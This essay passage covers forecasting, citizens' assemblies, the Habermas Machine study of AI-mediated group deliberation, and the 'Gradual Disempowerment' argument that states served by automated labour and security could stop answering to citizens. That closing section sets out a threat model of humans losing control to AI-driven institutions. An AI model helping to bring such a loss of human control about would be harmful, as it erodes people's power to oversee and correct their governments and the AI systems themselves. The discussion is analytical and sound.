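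Governments have shown interest in forecasting but have not relied on it much. From 2010 to 2020, American intelligence agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which analysts bet on events and the prices served as probabilities. In 2020, British officials set up a similar forecasting site, Cosmic Bazaar, where some 1,300 people made more than 10,000 forecasts in about a year. Leaders can ignore a forecast as easily as a report, and there is little public evidence that either project changed a major decision.

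Scoring forecasters also works badly for catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of nuclear war at 1% and another puts it at 0.1%. After fifty years without nuclear war, their average scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, a difference too small to show who is better. In a 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert said 3%. The two groups debated for months but barely changed their estimates.

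Their shorter-term predictions are easier to check. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups were too sceptical, the superforecasters more so, but one result doesn't prove the experts right about extinction.

AI could at least make ordinary forecasts cheap. In ForecastBench, an ongoing contest between people and AI models, superforecasters scored 0.081 in October 2025 and the best model scored 0.101 (lower is better). Its organisers extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a plausible range from the end of 2025 to early 2028. A city health department could then ask for thousands of forecasts a day. However, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes, so a forecast that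 a hundred of them agree on may be little more reliable than a forecast from one.

### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, organisers choose people by lottery to represent the population. The members hear experts, discuss a question over several weekends and make recommendations. They needn't seek re-election or raise money, so the public has less reason to suspect their motives. That could help the honest mayor who is afraid to build a large levee, because an assembly could recommend it instead.

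Ireland has the best-known successful citizens' assembly. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades. The next year 66% of voters agreed in a referendum. But Ireland's assemblies don't always predict the public's view. In 2024 voters heavily rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that grew out of another assembly. The government had altered the assembly's proposed wording before the vote.

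Elsewhere, politicians have often dropped or weakened assemblies' proposals. President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter". He then rejected some and weakened others, and members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Two-thirds of voters in Iceland backed a draft constitution that ordinary citizens had helped to write, but parliament never adopted it. In the Canadian province of British Columbia, 58% voted for the new electoral system an assembly had proposed, but the rules required 60%. An assembly seems most useful to politicians who already want to act but need public support.

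### The Habermas Machine

Assemblies are slow and expensive, and confident speakers can dominate them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested whether an AI system could do part of the work. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that rational people would reach agreement if they could debate under ideal conditions. In all, 5,734 adults in Britain took part, typically in groups of five. Each round took about fifteen minutes:

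1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One AI model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best.
3. Members ranked the leading drafts, then privately criticised the winner.
4. The system revised the statement using their criticisms, and members ranked the new versions.

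To compare the system with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups a mediator and promised a bonus for every statement the others preferred. Members preferred the system's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who had some training but weren't professionals. The system's statements were about 20% longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

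People also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 points and one split 4–1 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, as it would if one group in five went from 3–2 to 4–1 and the others stayed the same. People who only read one another's opinions moved no closer. But groups also converged when a human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come more from mediation itself than from AI.

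Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and their views got about 29% of the weight in the first statements, then 36% after the criticisms. Opinion still shifted towards the majority more often than away from it.

Two hundred people chosen to represent the British population later used the system in three weekly online sessions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter Britain rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reaching net-zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The sessions had no expert witnesses, and the system doesn't check facts, so a badly informed group could agree on something false.

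*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that people have speculated a lot about such tools but tested them relatively little. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, a critic accepts the statistics but thinks AI should support the human relationships that make democracy work. Members of a Habermas Machine group never meet, which spares them embarrassment but gives them little chance to build trust. Real communities have begun using related tools. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, went online to suggest ideas for their city and vote on one another's suggestions. Software from Google summarised the results, which city leaders were free to ignore.

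### Ignorance or conflict?

Better information can settle a conflict that rests on a mistake. The two AI companies in the earlier example both rushed because one of them thought the risk of catastrophe was low. If a forecast that both trusted put the risk at 40%, neither would want to rush as long as it expected the other to be careful. Asking people for their opinions privately could also help when they keep their worries to themselves because everyone else looks calm.

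But if the trusted forecast were 10%, the companies would agree on every fact and still be in a prisoner's dilemma. They would need a binding rule, which no forecast or well-written group statement can supply. The volunteers in the Habermas Machine experiment had nothing to lose by agreeing, whereas the climate and pandemic talks have stalled over sacrifices such as closing a coal mine or giving up a share of a vaccine.

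These tools can still make binding rules easier to reach. Countries cooperate much more readily when they know where a threshold lies, and forecasters might narrow the range of where it could be. An assembly can show legislators that the public would accept sacrifices that the legislators had assumed would lose them votes. Sudan's famine was a different kind of failure, because the people with power cared too little about the victims' hunger, and better forecasts wouldn't have changed that.

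### When rulers no longer need people

AI could also weaken governments' reasons for listening to people. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without a sudden takeover or a hostile machine. States and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, spending and consent. If AI does the work, they need people less, even if each step towards that point looks sensible.

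A government that gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages can't survive a general strike for long, but one that gets 5% from wages and the rest from a few companies whose machines do nearly everything can wait out the strike. It could still hold elections, but Sen's argument relies on rulers fearing the result, and a ruler with automated police and soldiers could ignore it more safely. Companies and governments that kept people in charge might also fall behind those that didn't, which would make this an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense, one that hardly anyone chose. Kulveit and colleagues don't think the loss is inevitable, but they say preventing it would take substantial regulation, international coordination and new research.

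One reply is that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them because they vote. This is a good point as long as elections bind the government. But pensioners also live among workers, officials and soldiers who would object if the state abandoned them, and nobody has seen a democracy in which almost everyone does as little paid work as pensioners do.

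People could also use AI to defend themselves. If every citizen had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn her when a proposed law would reduce her influence, and it could help her organise against it. She would then know she was losing power, but she would still need some way to stop it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose power. This may not hold, because people who are losing their jobs and influence may use the influence they have left to fight back. American towns that voted against data centres in 2026 were already slowing construction slightly, though mostly for local reasons.

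States that live on oil offer a rough comparison, because they too can fund themselves without taxing many people. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo later disputed this after following countries over a much longer period. Norway was already a well-established democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can evidently survive when a government doesn't depend on its citizens for money, but Norway still needs people to staff its ministries and army.
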